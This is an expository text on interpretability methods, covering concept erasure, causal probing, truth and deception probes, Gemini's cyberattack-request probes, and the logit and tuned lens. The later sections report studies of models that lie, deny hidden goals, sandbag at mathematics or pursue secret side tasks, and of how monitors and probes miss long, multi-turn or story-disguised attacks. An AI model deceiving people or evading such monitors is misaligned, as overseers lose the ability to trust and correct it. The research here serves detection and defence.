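2. Train a linear classifier with weight matrix $W$ to predict the labels.
3. Project every state onto the null space of $W$, which is the set of vectors that $W$ maps to zero. If $W$ has a single row $w$, this means subtracting the component along $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

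4. Train a new classifier on the projected states and project again, until a new classifier is at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Feed the remaining states to BERT's word-prediction layer and compare its predictions with the original ones.

The repetition is necessary because a classifier can usually recover a property from several directions, and a new classifier will find those the earlier ones missed. Steps 2 to 4 are called iterative nullspace projection.

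Any large edit may harm a model's predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions from the original states. In the table below, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and before any edit it predicted that word correctly about 94% of the time. All figures are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removing random directions | Word accuracy after removing the property |
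|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

BERT fairly clearly uses information about the 12 part-of-speech tags to predict words. Removing 264 random directions lowered its accuracy by about 4 points, while removing the part-of-speech directions lowered it by 32. A probe also found the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, far better than guessing, but removing that information slightly improved BERT's word predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them in the last one.

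They also concluded that dependency labels, which record each word's grammatical relation to another word, are important for prediction, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Removing the label information meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states, and removing 738 random dimensions did nearly as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the target words hidden from BERT, as they are during most of its training, both kinds of removal left accuracy at 4.67%.

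The types of error are more informative than the average loss. With the target words hidden, removing the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered BERT's accuracy on determiners (words such as "the") from 82.3% to 16.6% and on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%. Its accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In sentences that the researchers inspected, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", "say" instead of "of", and "final" instead of "a". We would expect errors like these from a model that had lost the distinction between grammatical words and content words, so they are good evidence that BERT uses that distinction.

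Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and the effect of removing that property. But raw accuracy is a poor basis for comparing these properties. The named-entity probe has the highest accuracy in the table mostly because always guessing the most common label is right 86% of the time. If we rank the six properties by how far the probe beats such a guess, the same figures give a rank correlation of 0.77 with the loss in word accuracy. Six properties are too few to be conclusive, and the loss also depends on how many directions the procedure removed. Belinkov cites a study by Lovering and colleagues (2021) in which models tended to make predictions in line with a property when its description length showed that it was easy to extract. Ease of extraction may therefore be a sign that a model uses a property, though the result for phrase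 boundaries is a reason not to rely on it.

### Erasure can remove too little or too much

Nullspace projection removes only what a linear classifier can find. Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from intermediate layers of BERT and trained new probes on the layers that followed. When they deleted it from one of the first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, later probes were only 5.7 to 12.7 points less accurate than usual. The later layers had evidently used the remaining information to make part of speech linearly decodable again. So if erasing a property from an early layer doesn't change a model's output, the model may have rebuilt the property and used it.

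Erasure can also destroy other information, as Kumar and colleagues found when they deleted probe directions. Elazar and colleagues tried to check for this by retraining the word-prediction layer with the correct labels restored. Accuracy recovered to at least 92.7% for every property except dependency labels, where it reached only 73.8%. Recovery means that losing the property is enough to explain the damage, but they acknowledge that the projection may still have removed unrelated properties. Amini and colleagues say it is often impossible to ensure that an edit to a hidden state changes only the intended property, and that causal conclusions should then be viewed with caution. They add that a newer erasure method by Ravfogel and colleagues removes far fewer dimensions, which reduces the problem.

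The same two faults can affect edits that change a property instead of deleting it. Suppose a researcher edits a model's hidden state partway through "The cats run across the yard" so that the subject becomes singular. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, judge such edits by two measures from Canby and colleagues (2024). *Completeness* measures whether the intended property has changed, and *selectivity* measures whether other properties have stayed the same (this is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity). They combine the two in a harmonic mean, which they call reliability:

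$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2 \times \text{completeness} \times \text{selectivity}}{\text{completeness} + \text{selectivity}}$$

An edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 has a reliability of 0.45, below the two scores' average of 0.6. An edit that changes the subject's number by wrecking the rest of the state therefore scores low on reliability.

Khorasani and colleagues also argue that the boundary a probe draws between singular and plural may not match the way the model encodes number. Their probe-free method moves the hidden state in the direction that most increases the logit of the desired verb relative to that of the original verb. They report that it is more reliable than earlier methods on two sets of grammatical tests, using Llama 3 8B and the much smaller Pythia 70M. However, the method is better suited to controlling a model than to finding out what the model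 represents. At the last layer, the direction for changing "is" to "are" is the difference between the two words' rows in the unembedding matrix. Moving the hidden state in that direction will favour "are" whether or not the model has a separate representation of grammatical number.

### Why a probe's weights can be the wrong direction to edit

Many experiments use the probe's weight vector as the direction to push along or delete. But the weights that best predict a property can differ from the direction in which the property changes the hidden state. A hidden state with two entries is enough to see this. Let $s$ be the signal we want to recover and $n$ some unrelated activity, independent of $s$, and suppose both have mean zero and variance one. The entries are

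$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The best linear probe for $s$ has the weights $(1, -1)$, because $x_1 - x_2 = s$ exactly. The second entry contains nothing about $s$, but subtracting it cancels the noise in the first. Increasing $s$ by one, however, changes the hidden state by $(1, 0)$, not $(1, -1)$.

Now suppose that the later layers read the sum $x_1 + x_2 = s + 2n$. The model does use $s$, since raising $s$ by one raises the sum by one. But if a researcher pushes the state by $\alpha$ along the probe's weights, the sum becomes

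$$(x_1 + \alpha) + (x_2 - \alpha) = x_1 + x_2$$

and nothing downstream changes. The probe's own output, meanwhile, rises by $2\alpha$, so the edit would look very successful to anyone who checked it with the probe. It would be wrong to conclude from this failed edit that the model does not use $s$.

Haufe and colleagues (2014) described this problem in neuroimaging, where a decoder can give a large weight to a channel that carries no signal. In our example, $x_2$ is such a channel. To find the direction that encodes $s$, we can instead compute the covariance of each entry with $s$, which is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. For a yes-or-no property, the difference-of-means probe gives the same direction. However, the direction from either method will also include part of any other property that correlates with $s$.

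The example also shows how erasure can go wrong. Deleting the direction $(1, -1)$ replaces both entries with their average, $s/2 + n$. Their sum is still $s + 2n$, so the later layers receive the same input as before. But a new probe can still partly predict $s$ from the average, so the procedure continues and deletes the only direction left, which reduces the state to $(0, 0)$ and removes $n$ as well. A model that used only $n$ would then fail too, which might look like evidence that it had used $s$. Here the control would reveal the mistake, since removing any two distinct directions from a two-dimensional state leaves nothing. The erasure of dependency labels from BERT, which removed 738 of 768 dimensions, is close to this extreme.

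### Probes that predict well and change nothing

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied a related problem in probes that predict a number, such as a year of birth. The standard way to fit such a probe is ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared prediction error. *Ridge regression* adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. To compare the two, they split the hidden states into principal components, which are directions along which the states vary independently of each other in the sense of having no correlation. With $n$ examples, the weight on a component is

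$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda / n}$$

where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the component's covariance with the target in the sample and $\sigma^2$ is its variance. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary least squares.

In a finite sample, a component unrelated to the target will still have a small covariance with it, typically about $\sigma \sigma_f / \sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Least squares divides this by $\sigma^2$, so the weight is about $\sigma_f / (\sigma \sqrt{n})$, which grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks. With 8,000 examples and $\sigma_f = 1$, an irrelevant component with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets a typical weight of about 1.1. A ridge penalty of $\lambda = 10{,}000$ reduces this to about 0.00009. Least squares can thus put much of its weight on directions in which the hidden states hardly vary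 and which the model may not use.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 language model, with prompts that gave a person's name followed by "was born in 19". They fitted probes to the hidden state at the end of the name after layer 8, using 8,000 prompts. To test a direction, they took two people, say one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and replaced the component of the first person's hidden state along that direction with the second person's. If the model uses the direction for birth year, its predicted decade should move toward the 1980s. They chose the ridge penalty that made these swaps work best. They also used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction to make the swaps succeed rather than to predict birth year from the hidden state.

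| Direction | Error in predicting birth year | Error after the swap | Variance along the direction | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge regression | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The error after the swap is the mean squared difference, in decades, from the second person's decade of birth. With no intervention, it would also be 13.7. The least-squares direction predicted birth year best but had practically no effect on the model's answer. The ridge direction predicted it less well but roughly halved the error after the swap.

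In this case, a test on new data would have shown that the least-squares probe was overfitted. It had 4,096 weights to fit and only about twice as many examples. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the data, its error was 0.05 on the training examples and 0.38 on the held-out ones, while the ridge probe's error barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28. But low error on new data doesn't guarantee that steering with a probe will work. They also studied a small transformer trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states, for which they could calculate the exact probability that the model should assign to each state. The least-squares probe's error on held-out sequences was less than a tenth of the ridge probe's (0.00043 against 0.0049), but steering with it still had almost no effect.

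The toy result is an extreme case. In the main version of that experiment, which used every possible sequence of up to eight tokens, one direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ (a standard deviation of about a billionth) held 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Variance that small means numerical rounding may have affected the result. The Llama results are closer to ordinary practice, but they come from one model and one property. The theory covers regression, whereas most probes are classifiers.

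Ridge regression helps in our two-entry example. The ridge probe's weights are proportional to $(1 + \mu, -1)$, where $\mu = \lambda/n$, so its direction turns from $(1, -1)$ toward $(1, 0)$ as the penalty grows. Pushing the state along it then changes the sum that the later layers read. But the right penalty depends on how the model uses the state, and Emneby and colleagues needed interventions to find it, so a regularised probe still has to be tested causally.

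### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Sometimes an edit based on a probe works as intended. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, on records of Othello moves, and trained probes to recover which tile was on each square. In Othello, a player must place a tile so that it traps a line of the opponent's tiles, so changing one tile from black to white makes some moves legal and others illegal. A researcher can work out which in advance.

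Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes altering the network's activity so that the probe detects a white tile on a square such as e4 where it previously detected a black one. The network then makes moves that better suit the altered board. Its input, the record of moves, is unchanged, so the new moves must result from the edit. Like the change from Austin to Sacramento in Claude 3.5 Haiku, this is stronger evidence than a loss of accuracy after erasure that the network uses what the probe reads.

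The choice of labels matters for such edits too. A researcher who looked for a linear black-or-white direction to push along, and didn't try the "mine" and "yours" labels of Nanda and colleagues, might have found no effect and wrongly concluded that the network did not use the board. In Othello, researchers can calculate the true board from the moves, but Chalmers points out that correct labels for a probe are much harder to get in realistic settings.

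### When does a hidden state represent something?

Philosophers have debated for decades what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another. Chalmers divides most of the proposed principles into two kinds. Under information principles, what a state represents depends on what causes it or correlates with it. For example, a neuron represents edges at a certain angle because it tends to fire when such edges are present. Under use principles, what a state represents depends on the processing and behaviour it brings about. Probing relies on information, while activation patching, in Chalmers's view, relies almost entirely on use.

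Jacqueline Harding applied these ideas to language models in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). She starts from the intuition that models perform language tasks by representing properties of the text. According to the summary in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), she sets three conditions for saying that a probe has found a representation of a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible in principle for the activations to misrepresent the property.

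The last condition addresses a weakness of purely informational theories. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, under which a state carries the information that something is true only if its probability is 1, given the state and suitable background conditions. A state therefore cannot carry false information, so if representing something were the same as carrying information about it, no system could misrepresent the world. Definitions based on entropy, such as those behind information-theoretic probing, allow for errors because they don't require a perfect correlation.

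The Othello network seems to meet all three of Harding's conditions. The probe recovers the tile on e4, and editing the network's internal state changes its moves. After the edit, the network plays as if e4 held a white tile when the moves so far have put a black one there, which is a natural case of misrepresentation. Phrase boundaries in BERT's final layer meet the information condition but, based on Elazar and colleagues' experiment, seem to fail the condition of use.

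Not everyone accepts that misrepresentation should be a separate condition. Chalmers regards it more as a requirement on a good theory of representation than as something that helps determine what a state represents. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, leaves it out of the four conditions he considers sufficient: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. In his example, a map of Toronto carries information about both the streets and the ink available at the factory that printed it, but a traveller's behaviour has nothing to do with the ink, so for the traveller the map represents only the streets. The past-tense models of Ravichander and colleagues likewise carry information about tense that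 has little to do with their behaviour.

Use alone does not establish what a state represents either. Chalmers says that use principles often leave the content of a state indeterminate, and that philosophers increasingly combine them with information principles. Emneby and colleagues cite a related concern from Makelov and colleagues (2024) that an intervention can push activations to values that never occur naturally and so activate pathways the network never uses. For instance, pushing along some direction might make a model write about cats even though the state hardly varies along that direction when the model reads about cats. The direction would then carry almost no information about cats, and a researcher who had only run the intervention would not know this.

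## When is a probe useful even if the model does not use what it reads?

A probe can be a good detector even if the model ignores the information it reads. Yetman notes that someone deciding whether to send firefighters can treat smoke as a proxy for fire. This works because smoke and fire occur together, whether or not the smoke affects the fire. Similarly, a company could run a probe on a deployed model's hidden states to flag conversations for review. The probe is useful if it catches enough of the conversations that need review, with few enough false alarms, on the model's real traffic.

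The claim that a probe detects deception is about its error rates on some population of texts, which we can measure. Testing whether the model has a deception variable that it acts on requires interventions, because that is a claim about mechanism. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, illustrate the difference with a man whose uncle is always wrong about stock prices. The man can forecast prices accurately by reversing his uncle's predictions. His forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not the uncle's views, since the uncle buys shares according to his own predictions. The method also stops working if the uncle's judgement improves.

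In an extreme case, *AgentDecept* (2026) fed records of Gemini working as an agent with tools to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied linear probes to that second model's hidden states. The probe for falsification ranked positive examples above negative ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe had no access to Gemini's hidden states, so it cannot have been reading whatever variable Gemini acted on.

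The same experiment shows why AUROC alone is a poor guide to a detector's value. The probe caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification when its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. AUROC covers every threshold, but a monitor has to work at one that gives few false alarms. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 90% of deceptive replies and flags 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 replies, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, so only about one flag in twelve will be right.

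### Truth probes and the word "not"

Researchers have studied generalisation more closely in probes for truth than in other detectors. The early experiments used models that are now out of date, but the problems those experiments found recur in current work. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a model needs some record of whether a statement is true to predict what comes next. For example, a text is more likely to mention a misconception after "The sun orbits the Earth" than after a true statement.

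Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For five topics, they took a true statement from a table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made a false one by substituting a value from another row. They then trained MLP probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth, so that a probe could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. For OPT-6.7b, accuracy at the best layer averaged 71%, ranging from 61% on animals to 81% on cities. Probes trained on BERT's sentence vectors got 54%.

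Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. The table gives the range of accuracy, in percent, over three late layers.

| Test topic | Original statements | Negated statements, no negations in training | Negated statements, after further training |
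|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0–82.6 | 37.3–40.8 | 52.6–60.1 |
| Companies | 72.2–76.6 | 43.1–55.5 | 56.7–62.9 |

The further training included the original version of every test statement, along with negated statements from the other topic. Even so, the probes did only slightly better than guessing.

Accuracy below 50% is informative, because a probe that had simply lost the signal would get about half the answers right. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest how it can happen. Let $t$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $a$ be $+1$ if the things it mentions are closely associated, like Beijing and China, and $-1$ if they are not. In simple statements without negation, $a = t$. Adding "not" reverses the truth of the statement but leaves the association unchanged, so $a = -t$. A linear probe with the score $w_t t + w_a a$ therefore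 gives

$$(w_t + w_a)\,t \;\text{ without negation}, \qquad (w_t - w_a)\,t \;\text{ with negation}$$

Training on statements without negation affects only the sum of the two weights. If $w_a$ is the larger, the probe gets every original statement right and every negated one wrong. Including equal numbers of negated statements in the training data removes the correlation between $a$ and $t$, so the probe has to rely on $t$.

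Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that more varied data can fully solve the problem. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled, but a truth probe is meant to judge statements whose truth we don't know. Among settled statements, "true" nearly coincides with "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online", so a probe for any of these would pass the same tests.

Training without labels did not help either. Burns and colleagues (2022) had proposed training a probe $p$ on pairs of a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$ to minimise

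$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when one of them is close to zero. But both terms are also zero for a probe that gives 1 to every statement without "not" and 0 to every statement with it. Levinstein and Herrmann got roughly this result. In the last layer, their probe gave an average of 0.968 to statements without negation and 0.035 to negated ones, and its accuracy at telling true statements from false ones was 55%.

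Marks and Tegmark looked for a more general signal by building datasets that differed in topic and structure, including 1,496 statements about the locations of cities and the same number of negations. These datasets let them separate truth from the probability of the text. The correlation between truth and the probability assigned by LLaMA-2-70B was 0.85 for the city statements but −0.63 for the negations, so a probe that detected only probable text would fail on the negations.

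To find where LLaMA-2-13B might store truth, Marks and Tegmark gave it a prompt that ended with the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked for a verdict. They patched in hidden states from a prompt that named Toronto instead, one position and layer at a time. One group of states that shifted the verdict toward "TRUE" lay at the end of the statement and at its full stop, where the model could have processed the whole claim. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false "larger than" statements was the reverse of the one for "smaller than" statements, but in the 70-billion-parameter model the two directions agreed. Marks and Tegmark concluded that larger models represent truth more abstractly. They also reported that probes trained on one dataset transferred to others, and that editing the states could make a model treat false statements as true and vice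 versa.

In 2024, *Truth is Universal* reported a classifier designed to overcome the negation failure. It was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more complex lies.

### From false statements to deceptive models

A deception probe has to detect that a model is misleading someone, not just that a sentence is false. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on models given contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), these probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception that was not in the training data.

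Similar probes have not always transferred so well. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), most probes scored above 0.95 on one new set of deceptive conversations, but the best score on a role-playing set was 0.706. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had scored 0.964 on the role-playing set with the larger Llama 3.3 70B. The paper suggests that model size may explain the gap. It also points out that in both its training examples and the easier test set, honest and deceptive examples contained identical answers and differed only in the preceding instructions. In the role-playing set, the answers themselves differed.

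Even a perfect score may reflect the format of the data. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on lies about geography, science or history, with 12 facts in each field, and got an AUROC of 1.000 in every field, including those left out of training. It warns that the probes may have detected the lies' shared template. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that changing the writing style could badly disrupt probes that had scored above 0.96 on clean benchmarks. Training on a wider range of styles restored the average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on unseen styles.

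*The Truth Was Never Gone* contains the clearest parallel to the negation failure. Probes trained only on contexts in which the model complied had an AUROC near zero on deceptive ones, meaning that the ranking was almost perfectly reversed, while probes trained on a mixture reached 1.000. A likely explanation is that a probe trained only on compliant contexts can learn either the true answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same when the model complies and opposite when it lies.

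*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources to try to cover many such variations at once. It restricts the target to "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model has reason to treat as false. In most of the data, a reply contradicts something established earlier in the conversation, so the transcript alone determines the label. Restricting the target to falsehoods leaves out some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false.

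Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on AI agents that had a legitimate task and, in some runs, secret instructions to carry out another. After each tool call, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn. They measured suspicion as the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. On SHADE-Arena, a set of such tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was larger at low false-positive rates. For Qwen3.5-397B, at a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the secret task had begun than a monitor based on another large model, Kimi K3. However, they set each threshold using the same episodes they reported results on, so the false-positive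 rate on new traffic could be higher. They acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in realistic deployments.

Lies are harder to detect when a model has been trained to tell them. Cooney, Africa and Irving trained 13 models to lie and checked the models' written reasoning for evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. In *Did you lie* (2026), they report that detectors based on hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models merely prompted to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues had more success with seven of Cooney's models and one of their own, all trained to deny a hidden goal. For five of the eight, their probe separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 90.4% to 99.7%. But comparing the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying worked about as well, with a median of 91.3% against the probe's 90.8%.

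The probe did worst on a model trained to underperform at mathematics, with an AUROC of 63%. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not have "believed" it had the goal, and the score rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They may be right, but a low score could also mean that the probe missed a lie. They had to run further tests, including another way of reading the hidden states, to argue against that possibility.

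### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind trained probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). The findings informed the probes that Google deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The researchers deliberately tested on data that differed from the training data. Most of the probes had trained only on short prompts and ordinary conversations, while the long test prompts contained a request hidden among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. The table shows error rates in percent.

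| Classifier | Benign short prompts flagged | Benign long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 47.56 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 43.39 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 29.34 | 35.50 |
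| Selected probe | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 42.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 20.65 |

The linear probe fails on long attacks because it averages over the whole prompt. A harmful request that takes up 200 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt contributes only about 0.02% of that average. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and uses the highest. But when a probe takes a maximum, each additional token adds another chance of a false alarm. One variant that took the maximum over single tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the benign long prompts.

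Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but took 22 times as much compute. Disguised attacks remained difficult for every classifier with an acceptable rate of false alarms. Using Gemini itself as the classifier gave a slightly lower overall error than the selected probe but took more than 10,000 times as much compute. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain ones to Gemini. Sending about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either method alone, though these estimates were very uncertain.

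### Does causal use predict better generalisation?

A probe might generalise better if the model uses the direction the probe reads. If a model relies on a direction for truth in many contexts, it will make mistakes wherever that direction stops tracking truth, so training should keep the direction aligned with truth. Training does not maintain a correlation in this way if the model does not use it.

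There is little evidence that probes work better when the model uses the signal they read. Marks and Tegmark found that the directions of difference-of-means probes had more effect on the model's output than those of other probes, but the probes generalised only about as well. Emneby and colleagues' results are mixed. Their ridge probe, whose direction had a larger effect than the least-squares probe's, was more accurate on held-out names but less accurate in the toy model. The held-out names also came from the same distribution as the training data. Kumar, Hollinsworth and colleagues, and Kramár and colleagues reported improvements from more varied training data or better probe architectures. Those improvements did not depend on showing that the model used the signal.

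A direct test would take many probes that are equally accurate on the training distribution, measure how much intervening on each probe's direction changes the model's output, and check whether the probes with larger effects are more accurate on new kinds of data. The test would need to measure effects in more than one setting, because a model may use different directions in different contexts. For example, intervening on statements about cities can show that the model uses a direction when judging those statements, but the same direction may not track truth in a long conversation.

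## How do the logit lens and the tuned lens turn hidden states into words?

Before a researcher can train a probe, she has to choose a property and label examples of it. A vocabulary lens needs no labels, because every language model already contains a map from vectors to words. This map is the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which the model applies only to its final hidden state. The *logit lens* applies it, together with the final normalisation, to the hidden state after any layer $l$:

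$$q_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_l)\big)$$

For the Dallas prompt, a researcher could compute $q_l$ at "is" after every layer and note where "Austin" first gets the highest probability.

A writer known as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 and tried it on GPT-2. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023), the readings converged fairly steadily on the model's final prediction from layer to layer. Even the wrong guesses were often the right kind of word. After "model with 175", for instance, an intermediate layer favoured "million", but the text continued with "billion".

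The method works because blocks only add to the residual stream, so the final state is the state after layer $l$ plus everything that later blocks write:

$$h_L = h_l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

The logit lens leaves out the sum of the later blocks' updates, so it gives exactly the output the model would produce if those blocks added nothing. This will be close to the real output if the later blocks add little, or mostly reinforce the tokens that already score highest. Residual connections make that fairly likely, since each layer receives the previous state intact and only has to learn a correction. But the architecture doesn't guarantee it. A network could rotate its states at every layer and still compute the same predictions, in which case the logit lens would return nonsense until the final layer.

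### Splitting a logit among heads and MLPs

Researchers call the splitting of a logit into contributions from heads and MLPs *direct logit attribution*. It uses the same projection as the logit lens. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, apply it to the model's preference for one token over another, which they write as a single dot product. Let $u_t$ be the row of $W_U$ for token $t$, and let $v = u_{\text{Austin}} - u_{\text{Sacramento}}$. Then

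$$\log \frac{p(\text{Austin})}{p(\text{Sacramento})} = \mathrm{norm}(h_L) \cdot v$$

because the denominator of the softmax is the same for both tokens and cancels. If we hold the scale of the normalisation fixed, each attention output contributes $a_k \cdot v$ and each MLP output $m_k \cdot v$. Suppose that the starting vector contributes 0, an attention block 1.5, an MLP −0.5 and a later MLP 3. Direct logit attribution lists those four numbers. The logit lens shows their running total, which goes from 0 to 1.5, 1 and finally 4, except that it rescales the state afresh each time.

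Holding the scale fixed can hide the effect a component has by changing the length of the final state. Suppose the final state is $(3, 4)$, $v = (1, 0)$, and normalisation divides a vector by its length. The preference for Austin is then $3/5 = 0.6$. A component that wrote $(0, 4)$ gets an attribution of zero because its output is at right angles to $v$. But without that component the state would be $(3, 0)$, its length would be 3, and the preference would rise to 1. This indirect effect was small in the pair of models for which Chlenski and colleagues plotted it.

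We can split an MLP's output further into a sum of fixed vectors $w_i$, the columns of its second matrix, each multiplied by the activation of one hidden unit. Projecting a single column, $W_U w_i$, gives a score for every token. If the top tokens for a unit were "Austin", "Houston" and "Texas", the unit would directly promote Texas-related words whenever its activation was positive. Geva and colleagues developed this method in 2021 and 2022. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, found that it failed in the middle layers of his own models, where the raw projection gave unreadable results. He attributes this to a change of coordinates between the middle of the network and the end.

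### When later layers change the coordinates

A model with two-dimensional states and three tokens is enough to show the problem. Let the rows of $W_U$ be

$$\text{cat} = (1, 0), \qquad \text{dog} = (0, 1), \qquad \text{fish} = (-1, 0)$$

and suppose that the remaining layers rotate every state by 90 degrees anticlockwise, which takes $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$. (They can do this by addition, as a transformer must. For the state $(0, 1)$ they write $(-1, -1)$.) Leaving normalisation aside, the logit lens gives that state the following scores:

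| | cat | dog | fish | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens on $(0, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | dog |
| Model's output, from $(-1, 0)$ | −1 | 0 | 1 | fish |

The lens gives "dog" a probability of 58%, but the model gives "fish" 67%. You can't tell from the lens reading alone that anything is wrong. At this layer, the vector $(0, 1)$ leads to "fish".

The logit lens also fails on some real models. Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B on their example text. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the last input word, which is rarely a plausible next word. They also found that the pattern of variation in Pythia 12B's hidden states differed more between layers that were further apart, and that a few dimensions with very large variance appeared partway through the network.

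Even a plausible reading can be *biased*, in the sense that the lens consistently gives some tokens more probability than the model does. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probability for each token over a large body of text and compared it with the model's own average. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, measured by the KL divergence

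$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log_2 \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, although the larger model is 75 times the size of the smaller. A token that gains probability between two layers of GPT-Neo may therefore be one whose probability the lens systematically underestimates, and the gain need not reflect anything the model has computed about the text.

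### Training a translator for each layer

Belrose and colleagues' solution, the *tuned lens*, transforms the hidden state before applying the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\big)$$

The matrix $A_l$ can rotate or stretch the state, and the vector $b_l$ approximates what the later layers add on average. Together they are the *translator* for layer $l$. In the two-dimensional example, setting $A_l$ to the 90-degree rotation and $b_l$ to zero makes the lens's output match the model's on every input.

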